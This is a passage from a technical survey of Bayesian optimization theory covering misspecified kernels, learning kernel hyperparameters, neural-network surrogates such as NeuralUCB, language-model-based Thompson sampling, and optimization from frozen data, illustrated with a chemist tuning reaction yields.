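With nine runs at one temperature, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the ordinary 95% posterior interval extends 0.32 on each side, whatever the results are. The robust interval is wider, extending 0.52 on each side if the results average 0, as the prior predicts, and 0.97 if they average 5, which the prior makes extremely unlikely.

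In a simulation where the assumed length-scale was three times too long, the ordinary posterior was overconfident after three observations and remained so. The robust set started very wide but narrowed as data arrived. Neiswanger and Ramdas also compared search rules that used each kind of interval to look for a minimum. With the wrong prior, the ordinary rule failed to find it, and the robust rule mitigated the problem. With the right prior, both rules found it, but the ordinary rule did so sooner.

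The method still needs a restricted function class. The likelihood ratio depends only on a candidate function's values at the tested temperatures, so without a restriction any value would be possible at an untested one. The chemist has to choose the class, for example by limiting the norm or the slope. In the experiments, a tuning parameter restricts the class implicitly, which loses some of the theorem's robustness. The noise model must also be correct. When the true noise was twice the assumed level, the intervals began to fail, although raising the likelihood ratio to the power 0.75 gave promising results. Neiswanger and Ramdas prove that their intervals are valid but do not bound the regret of any search that uses them.

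### Whether a flexible kernel solves the problem

Misspecification remains a concern even with a universal kernel, such as the squared exponential. The RKHS of such a kernel contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded domain, but Bogunovic and Krause note that the norm bound B must be suitably large. Making the approximation error ε arbitrarily small therefore requires admitting rougher functions through a larger B, which widens the confidence intervals and loosens the regret bound.

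For example, the function f(x) = 1 − √x, for x between 0 and 1, falls steeply from its maximum at 0. It falls by 4ε between 0 and 16ε², so any function within ε of f must fall by at least 2ε over that interval. Under a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1, a function of norm B can change by at most B·h over a distance h, so the norm of any function within ε of f must satisfy B ≥ 2ε/(16ε²) = 1/(8ε). The table shows the resulting terms of the regret bound, without constants, for T = 10,000 and γ_T = 100 as before.

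| ε | Smallest possible B | B√(γ_T·T) | εT√γ_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 12,500 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 125 | 125,000 | 100 |

Since f lies between 0 and 1, the regret cannot exceed 10,000, and every row of the table adds up to more than that. The bound could be better for a longer search if ε shrinks as T grows. If B were exactly 1/(8ε), then with the best choice of ε these two terms would add up to about 0.7·√γ_T·T^0.75, which is sublinear when γ_T grows more slowly than √T. But 1/(8ε) comes from comparing only two points, and the true norm may be much larger. To choose ε and B well, the chemist would need to know how quickly the norm grows for her yield curve, and she cannot learn this from a finite set of results.

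Maran and Szepesvári argue that a richer model may not help even with unlimited data. Suppose the surrogate is a polynomial of degree m, which can amplify the approximation error by a factor that grows like √m. If the error shrinks only like 1/√m, the product of the two does not approach zero as the degree increases. A standard elimination algorithm widens its confidence intervals by this product, and they argue that it would keep testing poor options forever at any degree. Their example, 1 − √x, does not fit the argument, because its error shrinks like 1/m and the product tends to zero. The slower rate does occur for a curve with a cusp inside the range, such as 1 − √|x − 1/2|. Even on such a curve, though, a simple method that divides the range into small intervals and treats each as a separate option has average regret that tends to zero. It is an open problem whether the obstacle affects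 every algorithm that relies on global features such as polynomials and has the usual regret bound.

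## When the kernel's settings must be learned from the same data

Every bound so far assumes that the chemist knows her kernel's length-scale ℓ, its amplitude (the prior variance, set to 1 in the earlier examples) and the noise variance λ. In practice she has to estimate all three, and her only data are the results of the search. The usual method, as Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024) note in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, is maximum likelihood. After each result, a program looks for the settings that make all the results so far most probable. It maximizes the log marginal likelihood

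−½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + λI) − (t/2) ln 2π.

The first term is low when the kernel makes the observed yields improbable. The second term penalizes kernels that would have made very different yields equally plausible. Suppose two nearby temperatures give yields of 1.0 and 0.9, with amplitude 1 and no noise. A correlation of 0.95 has 4.7 times the likelihood of zero correlation, so even two similar results favour a long length-scale.

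When the kernel's lengthscale ℓ is refitted to the observed values, f(x) no longer has the posterior distribution that the surrogate computes, which undermines the confidence event that the regret bound relies on. Most of the data also comes from regions that already look good, so the fit may describe only those regions.

### How a long length-scale hides a peak

Suppose the chemist scales her range to length 1 and makes one noise-free observation, a yield of 0. The squared exponential kernel gives the following values at a distance of 0.25.

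| Length-scale | Correlation | σ | Interval μ ± 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.969 | 0.25 | −0.74 to 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.999 | −3.00 to 3.00 |

A peak of height 2 at that distance lies inside the second interval but outside the first. If the fitted value is ℓ = 1, the rule gives points there low priority, so the chemist never collects the result that would shorten the fitted ℓ.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) trace the problem to the GP in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*. Draws from a GP with a standard kernel vary at about the same rate everywhere, so under this model a few results from one region are enough to estimate the length-scale ℓ for the whole range. But a function in the RKHS can be nearly straight over most of the range and have one sharp bump. Averaging over many plausible length-scales doesn't solve this, because the results from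 the straight part make short length-scales improbable.

### Expected improvement can fail for ever

Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved that this kind of failure can be permanent. He studied expected improvement with noise-free observations. If the prior is fixed and f lies in its RKHS, the simple regret after n queries falls at least as fast as n^(−min(ν,1)/d), up to logarithms. But if the algorithm estimates the prior's parameters in the standard way, it never converges to the optimum on some smooth functions, even when the user sets upper and lower limits on the length-scale.

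For a given length-scale, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the amplitude (the prior variance) is the squared norm of the smoothest curve through the results, allowing for an unknown mean, divided by the number of queries n. That squared norm cannot exceed the squared norm of f. If f has norm 1, the estimated amplitude is therefore at most 1/n, and after 100 queries the prior standard deviation is at most 0.1, even in regions with no queries.

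If the surrogate's estimate in an untested region is 0.5 below the best result, the expected improvement there is about 0.2 when the standard deviation is 1, but only about 5 × 10⁻⁹ when it is 0.1. After 400 queries, the standard deviation is at most 0.05, so the expected improvement is at most about 4 × 10⁻²⁶. Close to the best tested points, where there is no such gap, the expected improvement can shrink as slowly as a power of n. The rule may therefore keep choosing points there indefinitely. Bull's result covers any estimate that divides the sum of squares by something growing faster than ln n.

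Bull also gives alternative estimators, chosen to minimize the constants in the convergence rate, and proves that they keep the rates of a fixed prior. The sum of squares doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so an amplitude estimate that doesn't divide it by n would avoid the collapse. Even so, *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) describes important open questions about the convergence of expected improvement.

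### Limits on the length-scale

*Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters* (Wang and de Freitas, 2014) extended Bull's analysis to noisy observations. The algorithm may fit the length-scale by any method that keeps it between a lower limit ℓ_L and an upper limit ℓ_U, and f must lie in the RKHS for ℓ_U. The regret bound for a rescaled version of expected improvement has a leading term of order γ_T^(3/2)·√T·ln T, with γ_T calculated at ℓ_L.

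Allowing a shorter length-scale therefore loosens the chemist's regret bound, whether or not she needs it. For the squared exponential kernel, the bound on γ_T is proportional to 1/ℓ^d, where d is the number of settings she tunes. Halving ℓ_L doubles it with one setting and multiplies it by 1,024 with ten. Ziomek and colleagues point out that the guarantee is no better than that of an algorithm that always uses ℓ_L.

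The upper limit is also hard to choose, so Wang and de Freitas lower it during the search. If their program picks five points in a row where the posterior variance is below the noise variance, this suggests that the surrogate is overconfident. The program then cuts the largest upper limit, for example by half, and fits again.

In their simulation, the objective has a broad hump of height 2 near x = 0.1 and a peak of height 4 at x = 0.9 that is ten times narrower. The ordinary method, which averaged over length-scales drawn from their posterior, settled on the hump and had not found the peak after 60 queries. Maximum likelihood did the same. The algorithm with the falling limit found the peak. The fitted surrogate was worse than no surrogate on this objective, because 60 random queries would have had about a 75% chance of landing on the part of the peak that is higher than the hump, even though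 that part covers only about 2% of the range.

### Shrinking the length-scale on a schedule

Berkenkamp and colleagues remove the need for a lower limit. Their algorithm, A-GP-UCB (the A stands for adaptive), starts with guesses ℓ_0 and B_0 and enlarges the function class as the search runs. In round t it does the following:

1. Set the length-scale to ℓ_0/g(t), where g grows slowly without limit.
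2. Set the norm bound to b(t)·g(t)^d·B_0, where b also grows slowly.
3. Compute the confidence width for this kernel and norm bound, and query the point with the highest score.

The factor g(t)^d appears because a function's norm depends on the kernel. Bull showed that when all d length-scales shrink by a factor g, every function in the old RKHS stays in the new one, and its norm grows by a factor of at most g^(d/2). Berkenkamp and colleagues use the looser bound g^d.

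The regret bound covers two phases. Until the class contains f, the confidence intervals may be wrong, and the chemist can incur regret of up to 2B per round. After that, the usual proof applies. If her first length-scale is five times too long and g(t) = ln t, the first phase lasts about 148 rounds, provided the norm bound is already large enough.

In the second phase, the class keeps growing even though it already contains f, because the algorithm cannot detect that it has reached the right length-scale. For the squared exponential kernel, this multiplies a term of the regret bound by g^(3d/2), not counting the growth of b. At g = 5, that factor is about 11 when d = 1 and about 3 × 10¹⁰ when d = 10. The bound is still sublinear, because any fixed power of ln t eventually grows more slowly than √t.

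For practical searches, Berkenkamp and colleagues choose g and b from the data. The user specifies a sublinear curve, such as t^0.9, for the regret she will accept, and the program enlarges the function class whenever its regret estimate drops below the curve. She can still fit the length-scale as usual and divide the fitted value by g.

One test of A-GP-UCB used a one-dimensional function that is almost straight except for a bump at the maximum. A method that averaged over fitted length-scales overestimated ℓ by a factor of about two and stayed at a local peak. A-GP-UCB found the global maximum almost as quickly as GP-UCB with the true settings, though with higher cumulative regret. In another test, the true norm was 4 and the initial guess was 0.25. GP-UCB failed to converge even with the correct length-scale, while A-GP-UCB converged after starting with a length-scale ten times too long.

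The theory made no visible difference in the third test, which tuned four settings of a classifier for handwritten digits. Every method found nearly optimal settings quickly. The ordinary fit also showed that two of the four, the dropout rate and the batch size, hardly mattered.

### Balancing several length-scales

A-GP-UCB never returns to a longer length-scale, even if the shorter ones bring no improvement. Ziomek and colleagues therefore keep several candidates at once. Their algorithm, LB-GP-UCB (for length-scale balancing), uses the values ℓ_0·e^(−i/d) for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each step multiplies the bound on γ_T by e, about 2.7, so some candidate is always close enough to the best length-scale to cost only a constant factor. Each round has four steps:

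1. For each candidate, calculate the regret bound it would have after one more use, and select the candidate with the smallest.
2. Run GP-UCB for one round with that length-scale, and add the result to a data set that all candidates share.
3. Drop any candidate whose average result is so far below another's that its own regret bound cannot explain the difference.
4. Add the next shorter candidate if the schedule g(t) allows it.

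Shorter length-scales have larger regret bounds, so the algorithm tries them less often. When the term γ_T·√T dominates the bound, each length-scale gets roughly a seventh as many rounds as the next longer one. If a short length-scale leads to much better yields, the third step removes the longer ones.

Ziomek and colleagues compare both algorithms with an oracle, a version of GP-UCB that is given the best length-scale ℓ\*. The table gives the order of the extra factor in each algorithm's regret bound relative to the oracle's, and the factor's value at g(T) = 5, ignoring constants.

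| Algorithm | Factor over the oracle | One setting | Ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-GP-UCB | g(T)^d | 5 | 9.8 million |
| LB-GP-UCB | d·ln g(T) | 1.6 | 16 |

If the norm is also unknown, the factors become b(T)·g(T)^d and d·ln g(T)·ln b(T).

These factors describe only the growth with T. The full theorem for LB-GP-UCB also multiplies the oracle's regret by (ℓ_0/ℓ\*)^d·d·ln(ℓ_0/ℓ\*), which the comparison omits because it stays constant as T grows. If the first guess is five times too long, this factor is 8 with one setting (d = 1) and 157 million with ten. The bound therefore improves on A-GP-UCB's for very long searches, but with many settings it is still too loose to be useful when the first guess is bad.

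In experiments with one to five settings, LB-GP-UCB did well on all four test problems. Maximum likelihood and averaging over length-scales both stayed at a local peak on Berkenkamp's function and at poor solutions on two materials design problems. On a five-dimensional test function whose smoothness varies across the range, maximum likelihood chose length-scales that were too long, while A-GP-UCB chose ones that were too short. The comparison somewhat disadvantages A-GP-UCB, because it and LB-GP-UCB both used a schedule that grows like √t, and at that rate A-GP-UCB's regret bound is no longer sublinear, even with one setting.

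LB-GP-UCB assumes the same length-scale for every setting and a known noise level. When the noise level is unknown, a yield of 0 at 60 °C and 1 at 61 °C could be due to a short length-scale or a noisy measurement. Ziomek and colleagues know of no method with a guarantee when both the kernel's settings and the noise level are unknown.

A simpler safeguard is to make some queries at random, since a wrong length-scale cannot influence them. Kim and Sanz-Alonso (2024), in *Enhancing Gaussian Process Surrogates for Optimization and Posterior Approximation via Random Exploration*, add such queries to GP-UCB and prove a nearly optimal rate for simple regret with noise-free observations. In a ten-dimensional test, random points covered the domain much better than points chosen for their large σ. But the proof assumes the correct kernel, so it doesn't show how much random queries protect against a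 wrong one. A chemist who makes every second query at random keeps losing yield on those queries, so her average regret does not fall to zero.

### Unknown smoothness

A wrong length-scale changes the constants in the regret bound, but the smoothness ν changes the power of T. Known methods rely on ν. Even Maran and Szepesvári's algorithm for misspecified kernels uses it to decide when to split a region. *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* (Liu and Singh, 2023) proves, for one setting, that no algorithm can have the best cumulative regret rate for two different values of ν at once.

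The reason is that low regret on smooth functions leaves too few queries to find a bump on a rough one. Suppose an algorithm has regret at most R on the smoother class, and consider a smooth function whose best region is better than the rest by about Δ. The algorithm can then make only about R/Δ queries outside that region. A function from the rougher class, with smoothness ν₁, could have a higher bump in any of about Δ^(−1/ν₁) places, and detecting it takes about 1/Δ² queries there. The queries run out when Δ is about R^(−ν₁/(ν₁+1)). The algorithm then misses the bump and loses about Δ per round, for a total regret of order

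T·R^(−ν₁/(ν₁+1)).

Liu and Singh show that CORRAL, a master algorithm that distributes rounds among several base algorithms, matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. The user must choose the ν at which CORRAL should perform best. Regret balancing, the scheme that Ziomek and colleagues adapted, doesn't require this choice but has a worse proven rate. The table gives the exponents of T for one setting when the candidates are ν = 1/2 and ν = 5/2.

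| Algorithm | True ν = 5/2 | True ν = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal algorithm that knows ν | 0.583 | 0.750 |
| CORRAL, tuned for ν = 5/2 | 0.583 | 0.806 |
| CORRAL, tuned for ν = 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Regret balancing | 0.653 | 0.875 |

Adapting increases regret only moderately here. At a million rounds, an exponent of 0.806 instead of 0.750 multiplies the regret bound by about 2.2, whereas tuning for ν = 1/2 when the function is smooth multiplies it by 10. Accepting the earlier penalty of εT doesn't avoid this limit, because the distance ε between two function classes doesn't shrink with T. The impossibility result applies only to cumulative regret, and Liu and Singh note that an algorithm can adapt optimally for simple regret.

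### Why simple fits often work

Maximum likelihood remains the standard way to fit the kernel's settings because it often works. Berkenkamp and colleagues say it is often good enough when the objective resembles a draw from a GP, so that a sample from one region is representative of the rest. Ziomek and colleagues cite statistical results showing that maximum likelihood recovers the kernel parameters for such draws as data accumulate. No such guarantee exists for an arbitrary function in the RKHS.

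In high dimensions, a sensible prior on the length-scale ℓ may matter more than any schedule. Two random points in a unit cube of dimension d = 100 are about 4.1 apart. Under the squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, their correlation is about 0.0002, so even a thousand queries leave σ close to 1 almost everywhere, and GP-UCB has little information for choosing the next query. Scaling ℓ with √d, to 10, raises the correlation to 0.92. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) used a prior that scales with √d and reported that ordinary Bayesian optimization then outperformed specialized methods on several high-dimensional problems.

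Using a long length-scale has a different aim from shortening it. A-GP-UCB shortens ℓ so that the search eventually covers the whole domain, which no practical search can do in 100 dimensions. A long length-scale gives up that guarantee and assumes that the objective varies slowly enough for a few hundred results to be informative. That assumption is a poor one if the best yield lies in a narrow peak. Ziomek and colleagues say such peaks are common in materials design, and in their tests a standard length-scale prior did not stop the search from settling on a poor solution.

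## Neural networks as surrogates

The surrogates described so far all use a kernel that someone chose, with at most a few settings fitted to the data. A neural network learns from the results which features of the input matter, which helps when the inputs are molecules or text and nobody knows a good kernel. But an ordinary network returns only an estimate, without the σ that the usual regret proof uses to build intervals containing the objective. Theorists get such intervals by showing that a very wide network behaves like a Gaussian process with a particular kernel.

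### The neural tangent kernel

Write θ for all the weights of a network, θ₀ for their random starting values and f̂(x; θ) for the output. Close to the start, the output is nearly linear in the weights:

f̂(x; θ) ≈ f̂(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient g(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the network's output at x. If training never moves the weights far, the network is approximately a linear model with features g(x), which is equivalent to kernel regression with the kernel k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′).

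In a wide network, training moves each weight only slightly. Suppose one hidden layer has m units, scaled so that changing one weight by 1 changes the output by about 1/√m. Training can then raise the output by 1 by moving each of the m weights by about 1/√m, because m · (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01 from a starting size of about 1, so the gradients hardly change during training. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, credit Jacot and colleagues with the exact result that, as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a limit, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which doesn't depend on the random starting weights and stays fixed throughout training. Training on squared error until convergence then gives the posterior mean of a GP with that kernel.

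For inputs scaled to length 1 and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(0, u), the kernel has a closed form that depends only on the angle between two inputs. The correlation is 0.958 at 10 degrees, 0.471 at 60 degrees and 0.159 at 90 degrees. At small angles, it falls below 1 in proportion to the angle, as it does for the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, the roughest of the kernels tabulated earlier, whereas under smoother kernels it would fall with the square of the angle.

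### A confidence bonus from gradients

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, turned this into a search algorithm, NeuralUCB. Its setting is the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees N options in each round, each described by a list of features, and the options may change from round to round, as with the chemist's varying batches of raw material. Regret compares her choice with the best option available that day. In each round NeuralUCB does the following:

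1. Give each option the score f̂(x; θ) + √β_t · √(g(x)ᵀZ⁻¹g(x)/m), with the gradients taken at the current weights.
2. Query the option with the highest score.
3. Add g(x)g(x)ᵀ/m for the chosen option to the matrix Z, which starts as λI.
4. Retrain the network from θ₀ on all results so far, with a penalty for moving away from θ₀.

The matrix Z records which combinations of weights the results have constrained. An option gets a large bonus if its predicted yield depends on combinations that no earlier query has constrained. If the gradients stayed fixed, the second square root would equal σ(x)/√λ, and NeuralUCB would be GP-UCB with the NTK.

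Z has one row and one column per weight, so for a network with a million weights it has 10¹² entries. Experiments usually use only the diagonal of Z, an approximation the theorem does not cover. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) replaces the bonus with a random draw whose variance comes from the same gradients. Its analysis also assumes that the kernel matrix is nonsingular.

### The conditions of the regret bound

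With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of NeuralUCB is of order

√(d̃T) · (√d̃ + B),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d̃ is the effective dimension, defined as ln det(I + H/λ) / ln(1 + TN/λ), and H is the NTK matrix over all TN feature lists that appear during the search. The theorem has these conditions:

- The true yields lie between 0 and 1, the noise has tails no heavier than a normal variable's, and the chemist knows T in advance.
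- Every feature list has length 1, and the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0. This rules out two parallel feature lists, and so also an option that appears twice.
- B is at least √(2 fᵀH⁻¹f), where f here is the list of true yields at all TN feature lists, and λ is at least 1 and at least 1/B².
- The number of units per layer, m, exceeds a polynomial in T, N, the number of layers L, 1/λ, 1/λ₀, 1/B and ln(1/δ).
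- Gradient descent takes steps of size proportional to 1/(mTL + mλ), and about TL/λ of them in each round, so that the training error doesn't dominate the bound.

Zhou and colleagues say that they assume nothing about the reward except that it is bounded. The algorithm is valid under that assumption alone, but its regret bound is useful only if B stays small. If the objective lies in the RKHS of the NTK, √(fᵀH⁻¹f) never exceeds the objective's norm in that space. For an arbitrary objective it can grow as fast as √(TN), and then the regret bound grows at least as fast as T. The chemist also has to supply B as an input, so she still depends on an unknown norm, now in a space that is harder to picture.

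The proof requires impractically wide layers. One lemma needs the layer width m to be at least a constant times T⁴N⁴L⁶·ln(T²N²L/δ)/λ₀⁴. For T = 1,000 rounds, N = 10 options, L = 3 layers, δ = 0.1 and the favorable value λ₀ = 1, this is about 10²⁰ units per layer, ignoring the constant.

### How large the effective dimension gets

The eigenvalue condition also works against the bound. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, point out that if every eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀, then

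d̃ ≥ TN · ln(1 + λ₀/λ) / ln(1 + TN/λ).

If λ₀ stays constant as the search gets longer, the effective dimension d̃ grows almost as fast as T, and the regret bound grows almost as fast as T^1.5. With T = 1,000, N = 10, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1, d̃ is at least 103. For noise with parameter 0.5, the theorem's bound on regret is then at least about 45,000, although regret cannot exceed 1,000 when yields are between 0 and 1. If λ₀ shrinks as the feature lists crowd together, d̃ can stay small, but the required layer width grows like 1/λ₀⁴.

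Deb and colleagues also give a second argument, which fails as written. It uses a list of yields at 45 degrees to every eigenvector of H. The squared cosines of those angles must add up to 1, so no such list exists with more than two eigenvectors. The inequality above doesn't depend on this argument. The result is about the regret bound and doesn't show that NeuralUCB itself has linear regret.

The information gain of the NTK, γ_T, leads to the same difficulty without any assumption about λ₀. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) reports that the best known upper bound on γ_T for ReLU networks with d input features is of order T^((d−1)/d), up to logarithms. This matches the Matérn formula T^(d/(2ν+d)) at ν = 1/2, with d replaced by d − 1 because inputs of length 1 lie on a (d − 1)-dimensional sphere. NeuralUCB's regret bound is of order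 γ_T·√T, so with this bound on γ_T it is already linear in T at d = 2, up to logarithms, and therefore useless.

Kassraie and Krause fixed this with SupNeuralUCB, a neural counterpart of SupKernelUCB with regret of order √(γ_T·T). Substituting the rate for γ_T gives a bound in which the exponent of T is (2d−1)/(2d). Salgia and colleagues extended the analysis to smoother units that output max(0, u)^s, where s = 1 is the ReLU. The exponent becomes (2d+2s−3)/(2d+4s−4), the same as for a Matérn kernel with ν = s − 1/2.

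| Input features d | NeuralUCB, ReLU | SupNeuralUCB, ReLU | Salgia and colleagues, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 1.400 | 0.950 | 0.821 |
| 100 | 1.490 | 0.995 | 0.976 |

An exponent of 0.995 is technically sublinear, but if R_T = T^0.995 exactly, the average regret takes 10²⁰⁰ rounds to fall to 0.1. With 100 features, using units with s = 3 reduces this to about 10⁴² rounds. These are worst cases over feature lists that fill the whole sphere, and the information gain could be much smaller for lists confined to a few directions. Salgia and colleagues note that the "Sup" algorithms also explore too much in practice. Their own algorithm, NeuralGCB, limits this by using lower as well as upper confidence bounds, and it beat NeuralUCB, *Neural Thompson Sampling* and SupNeuralUCB in their experiments.

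### Online regression instead of confidence intervals

Deb and colleagues try to avoid the effective dimension altogether. They build on a method by Foster and Rakhlin that needs no σ. The network predicts the yield of each of the N options, and the program picks every option other than the predicted best with probability

1 / (N + c · predicted shortfall),

where c is a constant. The predicted best gets the remaining probability. With c = 20 and predicted yields of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08. An option that the network underestimates still gets a turn now and then, so an underestimate does get corrected, which in GP-UCB only a valid interval ensures.

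The regret is then of order √(N·T·R_sq), where R_sq measures how much worse the network's successive predictions are, in squared error, than those of the best network chosen in hindsight. Standard results for wide networks give R_sq of order √T, and so regret of order √N·T^0.75. Deb and colleagues claim that a small random perturbation of the network's output lowers R_sq to order ln T, which would reduce the regret to order √(NT), up to logarithmic factors. Their result still assumes that the NTK matrix is nonsingular and that the layers are wide enough relative to T.

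I don't think this bound can hold as stated for every bounded reward function. Suppose the chemist must choose each day between two new additives that have nothing in common with earlier ones. Each is equally likely to give a yield of 1 or 0. The better of the two has an expected yield of 3/4, and whichever she picks has an expected yield of 1/2, so every algorithm loses 1/4 a day on average. This situation can be described by feature lists at right angles to one another, which keep λ₀ constant for any T. The regret then grows linearly with T, whereas √(NT) does not, so either the hidden constants must grow with the difficulty of the problem or the proof has a gap.

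The weak step seems to be the claim that the perturbed loss has a unique minimum and grows at a constant rate in every direction away from it. The loss in one round depends on a single result, and most changes to the weights don't change the prediction for that result. In those directions, the loss grows only because of the perturbation, which Deb and colleagues make smaller as the network gets wider.

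Even if the bound were correct, the factor √N would make it useful only for short lists of options. The bound exceeds T once there are more options than rounds, and the earlier example with ten settings had 10²⁰ options.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Deb and colleagues tested algorithms on six classification data sets turned into bandit problems. Every 500 rounds, they raised the frequency of the class that an algorithm was getting wrong most often. The version of their method with a logarithmic loss had the lowest regret on all six data sets. The networks had 100 hidden units, and the main runs did not include the perturbation that the proof depends on.

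### Real networks and the kernel regime

Wenger and colleagues tested whether networks of realistic size behave as the NTK predicts. They took an architecture with three layers of 128 units from a study of neural surrogates for Bayesian optimization by Li, Rudner and Wilson, and found that its predictions and uncertainties looked very different from those of the infinitely wide network. Making the layers ten times wider didn't reduce the difference much.

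A second test measured how much the gradients change when the weights move as far as training might take them. The measure must be below 1/2 for a theorem on fast training to apply, and it approaches zero as the network becomes linear in its weights. For a network with one hidden layer and 16 data points, it stayed above 1/2 even with ten million hidden units. In theory the change shrinks like m^(−1/6), where m is the number of hidden units, so halving it takes 64 times as many. For an image classifier trained on 400 pictures, the measure was many orders of magnitude too large, and more data increased it. NeuralUCB's theorem uses a different condition, but both rely on nearly constant gradients.

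Wenger and colleagues measured NeuralUCB's regret in bandit experiments on standard classification benchmarks. They set √β_t by the formula from the theorem, to a constant between 0.01 and 10, or by fitting the scale of σ to the data with marginal likelihood. A constant of 0.01 did best. The formula did second worst overall, ahead only of random choice, and often did no better than random. Networks with 1,024 units per layer did no better than networks with 100.

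The formula for √β_t contains terms for noise and norm, plus corrections for the network's finite width. With three layers of 1,024 units, λ = 1 and the unspecified constants set to 1, these corrections make √β_t about 4 × 10¹¹ in round 1,000, so the predicted yields have no influence on the choice of the next point. With 100 units per layer, √β_t is only about 20% larger. Each layer would need around 10⁷⁷ units for the largest correction to fall to 1. Zhou and colleagues used a constant √β_t in their own experiments.

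No one knows the best constant before the search, and finding it by trial and error uses the queries that the search was supposed to save. Wenger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the constant by marginal likelihood, which gave regret close to that of the best constant on these benchmarks. But the same method can make expected improvement settle permanently on a poor solution, and nobody has proved that it is safer with a network.

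### Language models as the search policy

A simpler approach freezes a trained network and uses it only to turn inputs into features. The surrogate is then a GP with a linear kernel on those features, and the earlier theorems apply to the extent that the objective is linear in them. This allows search over strings such as text or protein sequences, but step 2 of GP-UCB becomes the bottleneck. There are 20¹⁰⁰ protein sequences of length 100, and no program can score them all or use gradients to move from one to the next.

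Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, let a language model propose the candidates. A model that generates each text with the probability that it is the best one would carry out Thompson sampling simply by writing. Their algorithm, ToSFiT, starts from a pretrained model with a prompt that describes the task. Each round updates the GP, has the model generate a batch of candidates, adjusts the model's weights slightly, and then queries the true objective at one or more of the candidates. The adjustment increases

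V(π) = average over x drawn from π of μ(x) + √(−2 ln π(x)) · σ(x),

where π(x) is the probability that the model generates x. The square root plays the part of √β. It is 1.2 for a text with probability 0.5, 3.0 for one with probability 0.01 and 15 for one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so unlikely texts get a larger bonus for uncertainty. The distribution that maximizes V approximates the probabilities that Thompson sampling needs.

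The regret theorem assumes that the objective is a random draw from a Gaussian prior with known mean and covariance and a variance of at most 1, and that the noise is Gaussian with known variance λ. The expected regret is then at most

√(C·h·γ_T·T) + the sum over rounds of the expected shortfall in V,

where C = 4/ln(1 + 1/λ) and h is the average entropy of the model's output. The earlier bound for the exact version of this method grew with the square root of the number of possible texts, which made it meaningless here. Suppose the surrogate uses 256 features, λ = 0.25 and h = 50, which is the entropy of a uniform choice among about 5 × 10²¹ texts. The first term is then 6.7 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.39 after a million. This is too loose for a real search, but it does at least shrink.

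The second term, the shortfall, is the gap between the language model's V and the highest V that any distribution could reach. It adds to the bound as inexact maximization does in GP-UCB. Nobody can calculate the shortfall, because that would require knowing the best distribution over all texts, and the theorem doesn't show that fine-tuning makes it small. The training signal also comes only from texts the model generates, so although an excellent protein with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ has a bonus of 15σ, the model will practically never generate it unless training on other proteins raises its probability first.

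Menet and colleagues tested ToSFiT on three tasks, with 25 runs each and models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The model had to answer frequently asked questions with text resembling a hidden reference answer, find protein sequences with high computed stability, and write programs for quantum circuits that prepare low-energy states. ToSFiT found better solutions than the seven alternatives with the same number of queries. One alternative, Thompson sampling over 1,000 texts generated in advance, could not improve on the best of those texts. Another, FIBO, does not change the language model's weights and lists past results in the prompt, so the model serves as both surrogate and search policy. FIBO did clearly worse than ToSFiT, and in long runs it ran out of memory unless the prompt kept only the ten best results.

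The results depended heavily on the starting model. Removing the number of qubits from the prompt made the circuits much worse, and a model that started from uniform probabilities produced no valid programs. A high learning rate helped at first, but the model then lost what it had learned in pretraining and stopped improving.

None of these experiments meets the theorem's assumptions, because the objectives are fixed functions and the program fits the GP's settings by marginal likelihood. Menet and colleagues multiply the fitted amplitude to compensate for the overconfidence that Berkenkamp and colleagues described. The tasks may also suit the surrogate unusually well. In the question-answering task, the embedding model that scores the answers also supplies the surrogate's features, so the objective is probably close to linear in them. In the circuit task, the features include every measurement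 on a pair of qubits, so an energy made up only of such pairwise terms would be exactly linear in them.

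## What is lost when the true objective is no longer queried

GP-UCB keeps regret low because it tests every point it chooses. In many real searches, new experiments may be too expensive or too dangerous, so researchers have to use the surrogate to pick a design from old results alone. Optimism about uncertain points helps the search when each point is tested, but it hurts when no new result can correct an overestimate, even if the surrogate's confidence intervals are still valid.

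### The proof with frozen data

Suppose the chemist has run one experiment at 60 °C and one at 90 °C and recorded yields of 1.0 and 1.5, but the true yields are 1 and 0. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the posterior means are 0.8 and 1.2, and σ is 0.447 at both temperatures. With √β = 3, the scores are 2.14 and 2.54, so GP-UCB picks 90 °C.

Now the plant goes into production, and nobody measures the yield again. The bound on one day's regret, 2√β·σ(x), is still valid. It equals 2.68 here, and the true loss is 1. But σ at 90 °C stays at 0.447, so the rule makes the same choice every day, and the bound over T days is

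R_T ≤ 2√β · σ(x) · T.

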